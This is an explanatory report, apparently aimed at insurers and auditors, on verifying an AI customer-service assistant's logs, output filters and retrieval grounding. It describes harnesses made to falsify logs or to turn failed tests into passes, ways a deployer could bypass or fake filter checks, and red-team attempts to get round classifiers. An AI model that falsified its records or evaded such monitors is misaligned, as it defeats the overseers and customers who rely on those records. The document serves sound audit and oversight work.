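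The program links the entries into a chain by computing each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes cut to three characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash computed from | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, customer asks for a $250 refund | "GENESIS" and entry 1 | 7c1 |
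| 2 | 14:03, assistant pays $250 without approval | 7c1 and entry 2 | e94 |
| 3 | 14:05, customer ends the conversation | e94 and entry 3 | 2ab |

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to read "with approval". An auditor recomputes the hashes in order. The new text gives 50f, not e94, so the check fails at entry 2. If the employee has replaced the stored e94 with 50f, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because its stored hash depends on e94. But if the employee also replaces that hash with the recomputed value, b16, the whole chain is consistent. The auditor can then detect the change only by knowing that the last hash used to be 2ab.

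The retailer therefore has to deposit its latest hash regularly with someone it does not control. It could use a public timestamping service or email the 64-character hash to its insurer every night. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead anchors agents' logs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. With nightly deposits, an employee has at most a day to alter an entry undetected. Deposits also expose deletions at the end of the log. Recomputing the chain cannot reveal these deletions without an outside copy of the last hash, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has cut the chain short. Without that copy, deleting entry 3 leaves a two-entry chain that passes the check.

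A Merkle tree, another way of combining hashes, lets an outsider check one entry without seeing the rest. The program hashes every entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With three entries, it hashes the first two entries' hashes together, then hashes the result with the third entry's hash to produce the root. The retailer deposits the root. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the retailer hands over that entry and the joint hash of the other two, and the outsider recomputes the root and compares it with the deposited one. For a day of 10,000 conversations, each proof needs at most 14 hashes. An auditor can confirm that a planted conversation was in the log without reading any real customer's messages.

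Neither method catches an entry left out from the start. If the retailer's software never logs the $250 payment, it computes the hash of the customer's goodbye directly from 7c1. The chain has two entries, all its hashes are correct, and the deposited hash matches. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a harness and making the harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced, and all 28 chains passed the check.

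### A second record for AI agents

The same weakness affects most software for AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, adding entries without changing old ones, but the framework writes that log itself.

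*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding hash-chained log entries wherever the harness transfers information, such as when it reads from memory or shortens the conversation history. This would make it easier to trace why an agent acted. But if the harness writes the new entries too, an outsider still has no second source to check the log against.

Dai and colleagues tested a second source, a separate ledger that they kept while running the harness in a closed environment. The ledger recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. Comparing the ledger with the log revealed omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and fabrications or edits, which appeared only in the log. In a test with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false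 alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, which used only the exemptions the researchers had listed in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the final output of a tool never goes back to the model. An auditor who applies the method to a new log format should expect similar false alarms until the exemptions are adjusted.

A ledger of model traffic can also be wrong if the harness sends the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The researchers created this case by changing failed software tests into passes before either the model or the log received them. The model traffic then contained the false result, but the record of what the programs had done showed the real one in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The retailer's equivalent would be software that pays $350 but sends a figure of $35 to both the model and the log. The provider's records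 would show $35, and only the payment processor's would show $350. An outsider therefore needs independent records of both what the assistant wrote and what it did.

The deployer might also control the ledger. To address this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger. The method is promising but not yet a standard audit procedure, because this test covered one provider and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A retailer that wants to offer this evidence should ask its provider now how long it keeps copies and whether it would release them to an auditor.

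### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A shop's support assistant would not normally count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include job screening and credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. In general, the requirement applies to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

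Three articles matter most to an auditor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must do the same and also monitor the system. Data protection law can override both periods.

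A six-month retention period is short for an insurer. An auditor who arrives at the end of a one-year policy could find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs from the first half, and an injured customer may not sue until even later. Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

Technical standards may eventually specify what a log should contain. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final. The only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems by October 21, 2026 concerned quality management, according to that day's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). For now, an auditor has to agree with the deployer on what the log should contain.

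### Privacy and the cost of storage

Logs contain names, addresses, complaints and sometimes health details, so a complete log is also a privacy risk. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it and in some cases gives people a right to have it deleted. The AI Act leaves those rules in force.

If the retailer stores the text of conversations separately and puts only their hashes in the chain, it can delete a conversation without changing the log. When a customer has a right to deletion, the retailer erases the text and leaves the hash. The chain still passes the check, and an auditor can see that a conversation existed but can no longer tell whether the assistant gave that customer a false answer. A dishonest retailer could use privacy as a pretext for erasing its worst cases, so the auditor should ask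 how many texts the retailer has erased and see the deletion requests for a sample of them.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging details such as times and versions rather than raw text, and removing personal information where possible. This is sensible for a widely shared log, but an insurer investigating a claim will need the words the customer read. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a fixed period, limit access to a few people, and record each time they open it.

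Storing the logs is cheap. If each of the retailer's conversations takes up 50 kilobytes, including the retrieved passages, a year of logs comes to about 180 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would cost less than $5 a month. A second record for checking the logs would also be cheap to store. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept needed only 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, though it took up 2.78 times the space in the form they stored it. Protecting the data, answering deletion requests and searching millions of entries cost more than storage.

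### What an insurer gains from a log

Suppose a customer says a heater injured her after the assistant told her it was safe to use in a bathroom. With a complete log, the retailer can find the exact answer, the passage it was based on and the filter's decision, which may prove or defeat the claim. The insurer can also search for every other customer who received the same answer, estimate how many more claims may follow and have the retailer warn those people. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a log shows the order of events, not what caused them, so investigators still have to interview staff and judge who was responsible.

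A log prevents losses only if somebody acts on it. A fraudster might discover one night that the assistant grants a $190 refund to anyone who complains twice, and collect 100 refunds by morning. A perfect log would contain all 100, but the retailer would still have lost $19,000. If software had raised an alarm after the tenth refund and an employee had immediately switched refunds off, the loss would have been $1,900.

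The underwriter should therefore ask who receives these alarms at night and what that person is authorized to stop. An auditor can test the answer by arranging a burst of suspicious refund requests and timing the response. This test doesn't show whether monitoring reduces losses, which cyber insurers have begun to study by comparing claims.

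## Checking output filters

The retailer's log records that a filter passed the assistant's answer about the kettle. A customer or insurer who relies on that entry is trusting that the filter ran on this answer and that it catches harmful responses. An outsider can confirm that the filter ran on a single response, in some setups almost beyond doubt. To check how often it catches harmful responses, the outsider has to estimate a rate from hundreds of test cases.

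### How filters decide

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as blocking any response that contains a 16-digit card number. An auditor can read the rules and predict what they will do. However, rules miss any harmful statement whose wording nobody anticipated.

Classifier models are more flexible. Developers train a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe, and it then scores each new text. The deployer blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are well-known examples that anyone can download.

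A deployer can also have a second LLM judge each response against a written policy. An employee can change this filter by editing a paragraph of the policy, which makes it easy to adapt but also easy to break.

Large systems combine several filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. An outsider should test the combined system, because anything the first classifier lets through never reaches the second.

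Most public filter models look for categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. They may well let through a polite but false statement that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom. Filters for false statements exist, but they are slower and also make mistakes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Loki, an open-source program that picks out the claims in a response and checks them by web search. Loki caught 81 percent of the false answers in the test, but it also flagged 39 percent of the true ones and took about 16 seconds per answer on an ordinary server. An underwriter should therefore ask which harms a filter looks for, and only then how well it finds them.

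### Measuring recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the filter blocks. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it blocks. To measure both, the outsider assembles a test set of responses, has people label each one harmful or harmless under the retailer's policy, and runs the set through the filter.

Suppose the set contains 400 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, and the filter blocks 216 of the harmful ones and 110 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 54 percent and its false-alarm rate is 11 percent. Jin and colleagues measured the same rates for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

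The number of harmful cases needed depends on the recall, *r*, and on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way at 95 percent confidence, it is

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / 0.05².

Estimating a filter's recall to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 380 harmful responses if the recall is near 0.54, and about 140 if it is near 0.9. With only 50, the margin around 0.54 would be 14 points, and an outsider could not tell whether the filter catches two thirds of harmful responses or less than half.

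If the retailer's assistant writes 50 unsafe replies a day, a filter with a recall of 0.54 blocks 27 of them and lets 23 reach customers. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance, because the filter would also block 11 percent of harmless replies. Counting one reply per conversation, the assistant writes 9,950 harmless replies a day, so the filter would wrongly block nearly 1,100 of them. Only about one in 40 blocked replies would be harmful. The share was higher in the ToxicChat test, at 59 percent, because harmful texts were much more common there than in the retailer's traffic.

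No retailer would accept 1,100 wrongly blocked replies a day. It would raise the filter's threshold, which would lower recall. A supplier's recall figure is therefore of little use unless the retailer uses the same threshold. The outsider should measure both recall and the rate of wrongly blocked replies at the retailer's actual threshold.

The outsider can easily take harmless cases from the logs, but finding 380 harmful ones at a rate of 50 in 10,000 would mean reading about 76,000 random replies. Making harmful cases takes less work, for example by changing "not suitable for bathrooms" to "suitable for bathrooms" in a real answer about a heater. Two people should label each case separately and then settle any disagreements. At five minutes per person per case, labelling 380 cases takes about 63 hours in total. The outsider should submit the customer's message along with the response, since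 some filters judge the two together.

Some filters can also refer doubtful cases to a person, and their test results then depend heavily on how the tester counts referrals. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a single run of a filter that protects AI agents. Its recall was 94.77 percent and its false-alarm rate 11.70 percent if referrals counted as detections, but 0.80 percent and 1.51 percent if they did not. Almost all of its successes were referrals, which protected users only if somebody dealt with them. The outsider should ask for separate counts of blocked, passed and referred cases.

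### Using an LLM to label responses

Human labelling is expensive, so testers often have an LLM judge the outputs instead. The evidence on LLM judges is discouraging, and it also applies to deployers who use one as their filter.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* by changing the written policy and checking whether the verdicts changed with it. The judges mostly applied the standard of safety learned in training. A retailer's policy often forbids things that are harmless elsewhere, such as telling a customer which heater suits a medical condition, and a judge may pass such an answer despite the policy.

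*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1 percent of LLM judges' verdicts, beyond the variation seen when a judge repeats the same evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed close to chance on responses to hostile prompts, although earlier tests on easier material had found them reliable.

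If the outsider knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the total. Let *p* be the share of responses the judge marks as harmful, *s* the share of truly harmful responses it marks, and *c* the share of harmless ones it clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

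Suppose a judge with *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.95 reads all 10,000 of the retailer's replies from one day, before filtering, and marks 542 of them. The formula gives a true share of 0.5 percent, or about 50 replies. The uncorrected count is more than ten times too high because the judge wrongly marks 5 percent of the 9,950 harmless replies, or about 498.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *c*, which come from cases that people have also labelled. Even if people had checked 1,000 harmless replies to estimate *c*, the 95 percent interval for the retailer would run from zero to about 200 harmful replies a day. When harm is this rare, it is better to use the judge to select which replies people read. They would read the 542 marked replies in about 45 hours, instead of spending more than 800 hours on all 10,000. They would find about 45 harmful replies and, allowing for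 the tenth of harmful replies that the judge misses, estimate a total of 50.

### How well leading filters perform

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) ran 18 filters on 5,000 responses that three LLMs had labelled safe or unsafe by majority vote. The best-balanced filter missed 10.6 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 14.8 percent of safe ones. Several others missed far more, and some blocked large amounts of safe text. About 45 percent of the responses were unsafe, partly because Wu and colleagues included models altered not to refuse requests. A shop's traffic is very different, so these error rates may not apply to it.

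Suppliers often quote a single number, F1, which combines recall with the share of blocked texts that were truly harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 82 to 84 out of 100 for the leading filters on public sets of responses, and finds that the largest model it compared did worse than several smaller ones. F1 is a poor figure for an underwriter because a filter that misses many harmful responses can have the same score as one that blocks many harmless ones.

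The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail* gives a recall of 0.54 for Llama Guard 3. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a smaller version of the same filter blocked over 98 percent of harmful medical questions and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of harmless ones. False alarm rates vary just as much. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the questions in one chemistry set and 26 percent in a harder one.

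Filters also tend to do better on tests that have been public for some time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the filter with the best overall score, fell from 91.0 percent correct on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones, while one of IBM's filters lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that developers may have trained some filters on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder. With only 145 of them, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a drop of 57 points is far too large to be chance. An outsider who wants a fair result should write new prompts and keep them secret.

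A filter may also mostly catch harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven filters that screen requests, each set to raise false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary ones. The filters were between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to catch a harmful request that the model refused as one that it answered. In the part of the test where the model answered most often, they caught between 4 and 55 percent of the harmful requests it answered. All seven filters together let through more harmful requests than the best one alone at the same overall false-alarm rate.

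Karne studied filters that screen requests, but a similar lesson applies to output filters. If the retailer's model already refuses to write insults, a test set full of insults will make the filter look useful but give the insurer no information about its losses. The test set should consist of mistakes that the retailer's assistant makes or plausibly could make. Karne also found that retraining one filter raised its recall on answered requests from 0.24 to 0.89, so a result for one version may be badly wrong for the next.

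Developers that spend heavily on a narrow set of harms get much better results from their filters. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, down from 0.38 percent for the earlier system. At the lower rate, a filter would block five of the retailer's replies a day. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the classifiers, nobody found one approach that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. But these classifiers detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would not flag a false warranty.

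The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For one kind of misuse, however, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. AISI ran these adversarial tests on whole systems, of which a filter is only one part.

### Simple checks that the filter ran

Even a filter with excellent recall can't catch anything in replies it never checks. The easiest way to test whether the filter is checking replies is to use a harmless marker. The retailer adds a nonsense phrase to the filter's list of forbidden text, and the outsider asks the assistant to repeat it in planted conversations. If the phrase comes back, the filter did not check that reply.

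Seeing a forbidden phrase blocked shows only that the phrase list was active; the classifier behind it could still be switched off. To check the classifier, an outsider can take a random sample of logged replies, run the same version of the filter on them, and compare the results with the recorded scores, which should match apart from tiny rounding differences. A company that had switched the classifier off could still calculate the scores later and add them to the log, unless it deposits a hash of the log with a third party every night.

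The log should also show how often the system delivered a reply unchecked because the filter was too slow.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a system that gives stronger evidence about individual responses. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or alter it. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it loaded. Phones use similar areas to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them out.

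In the retailer's case, the program in the protected area would contain the filter and its settings. All messages to and from the assistant would pass through this program. The retailer would load its own assistant afterwards, so its system prompt could stay private.

When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. After the assistant answers a customer's question about the kettle, the program hashes the question and answer together, which produces a commitment to both. The hardware puts the measurement and the commitment into one document and signs it with a key that the retailer cannot obtain.

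The customer, or an auditor, makes three comparisons:

1. The measurement in the document must match the one the checker computes from the published code of the program.
2. The commitment must match the hash of the question and answer that the checker has.
3. The signature must be valid under the public key of the company that runs the hardware, which in the experiments was Amazon Web Services (AWS).

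If all three hold, the answer came out of that exact program. The check took about 5 milliseconds.

To test the system, Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The check detected every change. This is good evidence that they built the system correctly, but they did not try to break into the protected hardware.

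The protection made filtering and answering 34 percent slower on average. Replying to a ToxicChat message, for example, took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour because the protected area needs far more memory. The difference in dollars is still small, with the price rising from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, or from $91 to about $1,700 a year. A busy retailer might need several such servers, but the total would still be modest compared with the cost of an audit.

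In the experiments, the protected program sent each text to an outside service, which ran the Llama Guard model and returned a verdict. The attestation proved only that the program had made the request, so the user had to trust the service to run the right model. In the version for chat users, the commitment also covered only the answer, so a dishonest operator could present a genuine attestation beside a question the user never asked.

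To find replies that bypassed the protected program, an auditor should compare the number of attestations with the number of replies the retailer delivered, and ask for the attestation of every planted conversation.

The filter in the experiments caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn that proof that a filter ran "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They add that a dishonest developer can study an open-source filter and get harmful answers past it, and that a flaw in the surrounding program could let the assistant bypass the filter.

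### Attestable audits and zero-knowledge proofs

Protected hardware can also help outsiders check the claim that a filter catches harmful responses. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running the auditor's test inside the protected area. The auditor loads an encrypted test set, and the company loads its encrypted model. The program runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation linking the score to that model and test. Later, each user can receive an attestation that the tested model produced their answer.

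Schnabl and colleagues tested language models, but they write that their method works for other AI systems, which would include filters. An auditor could use it to test a supplier's filter on 380 secret cases without seeing the filter's code. The supplier would not see the cases, so it could not train the filter on them. The score would still depend on how well the auditor chose the cases.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on an unprotected processor of the same kind, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The protection multiplied the cost by 2.2, and the lack of a graphics processor multiplied it by a further 21.7. The prototype wrote fewer than two tokens a second, so a 200-token reply would have taken almost two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps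 five times with graphics processors that have their own protected areas. Even the prototype's cost would be acceptable for a one-off test of a few hundred cases.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a hardware maker. Once the company has published a commitment to its filter model, it can prove that the model gave a particular verdict on a particular text. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes much longer than running the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of many filters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. At that rate, proving all 10,000 of the retailer's daily replies would take 45 machines running around the clock. Proving a random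 sample of 59 would take one machine a little over six hours.

These proofs are getting faster to produce. Xia and colleagues list a system from Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, which would cut the wait for a short reply to seconds. An outsider still needs to check what a proof covers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that a provider ran the model it advertised, but the first version leaves out separate classifiers unless the provider commits to them as well. A retailer could therefore show a valid proof for a reply that no filter had checked.

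Each method leaves something to trust:

| Method | What it can show | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Planted phrases and repeated scoring | The filter ran on the sampled replies | That the retailer did not recognise the tests or rewrite the log |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A known program handled this reply | The hardware company's keys and design, any outside service that runs the filter model, and the absence of flaws in the program |
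| Attestable audit | This model got this score on this test | The hardware company, and the auditor's choice and labelling of cases |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this verdict on this text | The cryptography and the proof software, and that the retailer acted on the verdict |

These audits assume that the hardware can be trusted. Song notes that this includes trusting the maker's master keys, the built-in software and the hardware's resistance to indirect leaks of information. Researchers have found weaknesses in several of these products, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from more than one maker. That makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since one broken product is enough to expose the secret test set.

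For the retailer, the simple checks are probably enough. If 59 randomly planted tests all show the filter running, it may still be skipping up to about 5 percent of replies. With 50 unsafe replies a day and a recall of 0.54, that would let through one or two more unsafe replies a day, on top of the 23 the filter would miss even if it always ran. An underwriter with a limited budget should spend it on the 380 labelled cases before paying for attestation that the filter ran. Attestation is worth paying for when recall is already high, or when the insurer has reason to think the deployer would cheat.

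## Checking retrieval grounding

Most output filters would pass a polite but false statement about a warranty. Deployers try to prevent such statements with retrieval grounding, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. An outsider can check this safeguard unusually well, because anyone who has both an answer and its source can compare them without access to the model.

### From document to cited answer

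The retailer's software first builds an index by cutting the returns policy, warranty terms and product pages into short passages and storing them in searchable form. Some systems search by keyword, while others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

When the customer writes about the broken kettle, the software searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the text it sends to the model. The model answers that the customer can return a faulty kettle within 60 days and includes a citation, which is a link to the passage in the returns policy.

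Any of these steps can fail. If the retailer shortens the return period to 30 days but forgets to rebuild the index, the assistant will keep giving the period as 60 days, with an accurate citation of the old policy.

The search can also miss the right passage, for example when the customer writes that the kettle "died" but the policy refers to "defective small appliances". The model may then answer from whatever passages the search returned. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case by another judge, probably because a party in that case was named Luther.

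Even with the right passage, a model may rely on what it learned in training instead. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training. When the prompt included a page with the current facts, two larger models endorsed an outdated claim about sports in 1 of 100 cases, but a small model still did so in 8 of 49.

Finally, the cited passage may not support the sentence. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the statement came from that passage. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the statement is grounded in the cited passage.

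### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot can link to a page that contradicts its answer, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight on the airline's website in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline stated that the policy did not apply after travel was complete.

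Moffatt bought tickets at full price and then applied for the reduction. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, its chatbot gave misleading information, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money by doing so. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

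The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's defence that its website had a page with the correct information. Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. It relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. The tribunal awarded CAD 650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to CAD 812.02.

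Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show whether the chatbot used retrieval. An auditor who followed the link could still have found the contradiction in a minute. Since the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, records of regular checks might help a deployer in a similar case.

### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that an outsider can use. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

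Suppose the assistant makes three claims about the kettle:

| Claim | Citation | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can return it within 60 days | Returns policy | Yes |
| The refund will arrive in five days | Returns policy | No, the policy gives no time |
| The heating element has a two-year warranty | None | No passage to check |

One of the two citations supports its claim, so precision is 50 percent. One of the three claims has support, so recall is 33 percent. The outsider needs both figures because an assistant could get high recall with very low precision by citing every page it had for every claim, or perfect precision with low recall by citing a source for only one easily supported sentence.

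The outsider also needs a rule for scoring partial support. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, gave half a point to a passage that supported only part of a sentence. The choice of rule can change the score considerably, so a report should state it.

Neither measure shows that the source is current or correct. If the index holds an outdated returns policy, the assistant can score 100 percent on both and still misinform every customer who asks about returns. The same problem occurs in legal research. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough, because a legal claim also depends on the date,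 the jurisdiction and the status of the source.

The outsider therefore has to check the documents separately. The retailer can export a list of every document in the index with its version date, and the outsider can compare that list with the policies now in force. This takes about a day for a few hundred documents.

### Running the check

The outsider should draw questions from real traffic, because customers word them in ways a tester would not think of. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* that eight legal RAG systems generally made fewer errors on questions associated with legal experts than on those associated with citizens or civil officers. A test written by the retailer's lawyers could therefore make the assistant look better than it is.

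If the log records the retrieved passages, the outsider can take a random sample of the answers customers received. Otherwise, the outsider has to put the questions to the assistant again and ask the retailer to show the retrieved passages.

The test should also include questions whose answers aren't in the documents. A customer might ask about the warranty on a product the retailer has never sold, or start from a false premise, such as "Since you now accept returns for a year..." The assistant should say it doesn't know, correct the customer, or pass the case to a person. The outsider should report these results separately, because including them would distort the rate for ordinary traffic.

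The evidence on questions with false premises is mixed. Das and colleagues found high error rates on such questions when people wrote them, but the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on this type of question. One reason may be that Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. An outsider should settle scoring rules like this one before the test.

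A planted document can show whether the assistant uses the index at all. The retailer adds a page about an invented product with an unusual warranty of 17 months, and the outsider asks about it. The model cannot have learned the answer in training. The retailer can then change the warranty to 19 months, and the outsider can repeat the question to see how long the index takes to update.

Two people should judge each answer separately, using the same written rules, and then report how often they agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose each checker marks 12 of 200 answers as unsupported, and nine of those are the same answers. They agree on 194 answers, or 97 percent. But if each had marked 12 at random, they would still have agreed on about 89 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

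kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.97 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.73, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Specialists achieve similar values. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person relabel 48 answers and got 85.4 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.77. Two law-trained checkers in *GANDR* (2026) reached 88.5 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.85.

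The checkers then discuss the six answers they disagreed on. If they decide that three of these are unsupported, the total is 12 in 200, or 6 percent. For a small rate like this, the Wilson formula gives a good 95 percent interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.06, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10 percent. If the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and gives one answer of the kind sampled in each, about 350 to 1,000 customers a day receive an answer without proper support. If each checker spends five minutes on each answer, the work takes about 33 hours in total. Halving the interval would take about four times as long.

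Many unsupported answers are true, so the outsider should also check whether each of the 12 was false. If three were, the rate of unsupported false answers is 1.5 percent, with an interval of 0.5 to 4.3 percent. This is closer to the rate of errors an insurer would pay for, but it leaves out answers that accurately repeat an outdated document.

### The 2024 study of legal research tools

Legal publishers were among the first companies to advertise that retrieval prevents false answers. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

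The researchers prepared 202 questions. Eighty were about general legal research, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions before testing, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look worst. They pasted each question into the product's chat window and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

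Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinating on about 17 percent. Westlaw's tool answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 percent, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval probably helped. But the LexisNexis promise held only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

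The study needed access to the products, though not to the underlying models. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for the Westlaw tool and agreed only after the researchers had published their first results. An insurer has more leverage because it can make access a condition of cover.

### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Legal tools appear to have improved since then, though the evidence comes only from companies that agreed to a test. In Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions without knowing which product had written them. Three legal products and ChatGPT were 78 to 81 percent accurate. But Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. False citations also keep reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264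 of them from 2026.

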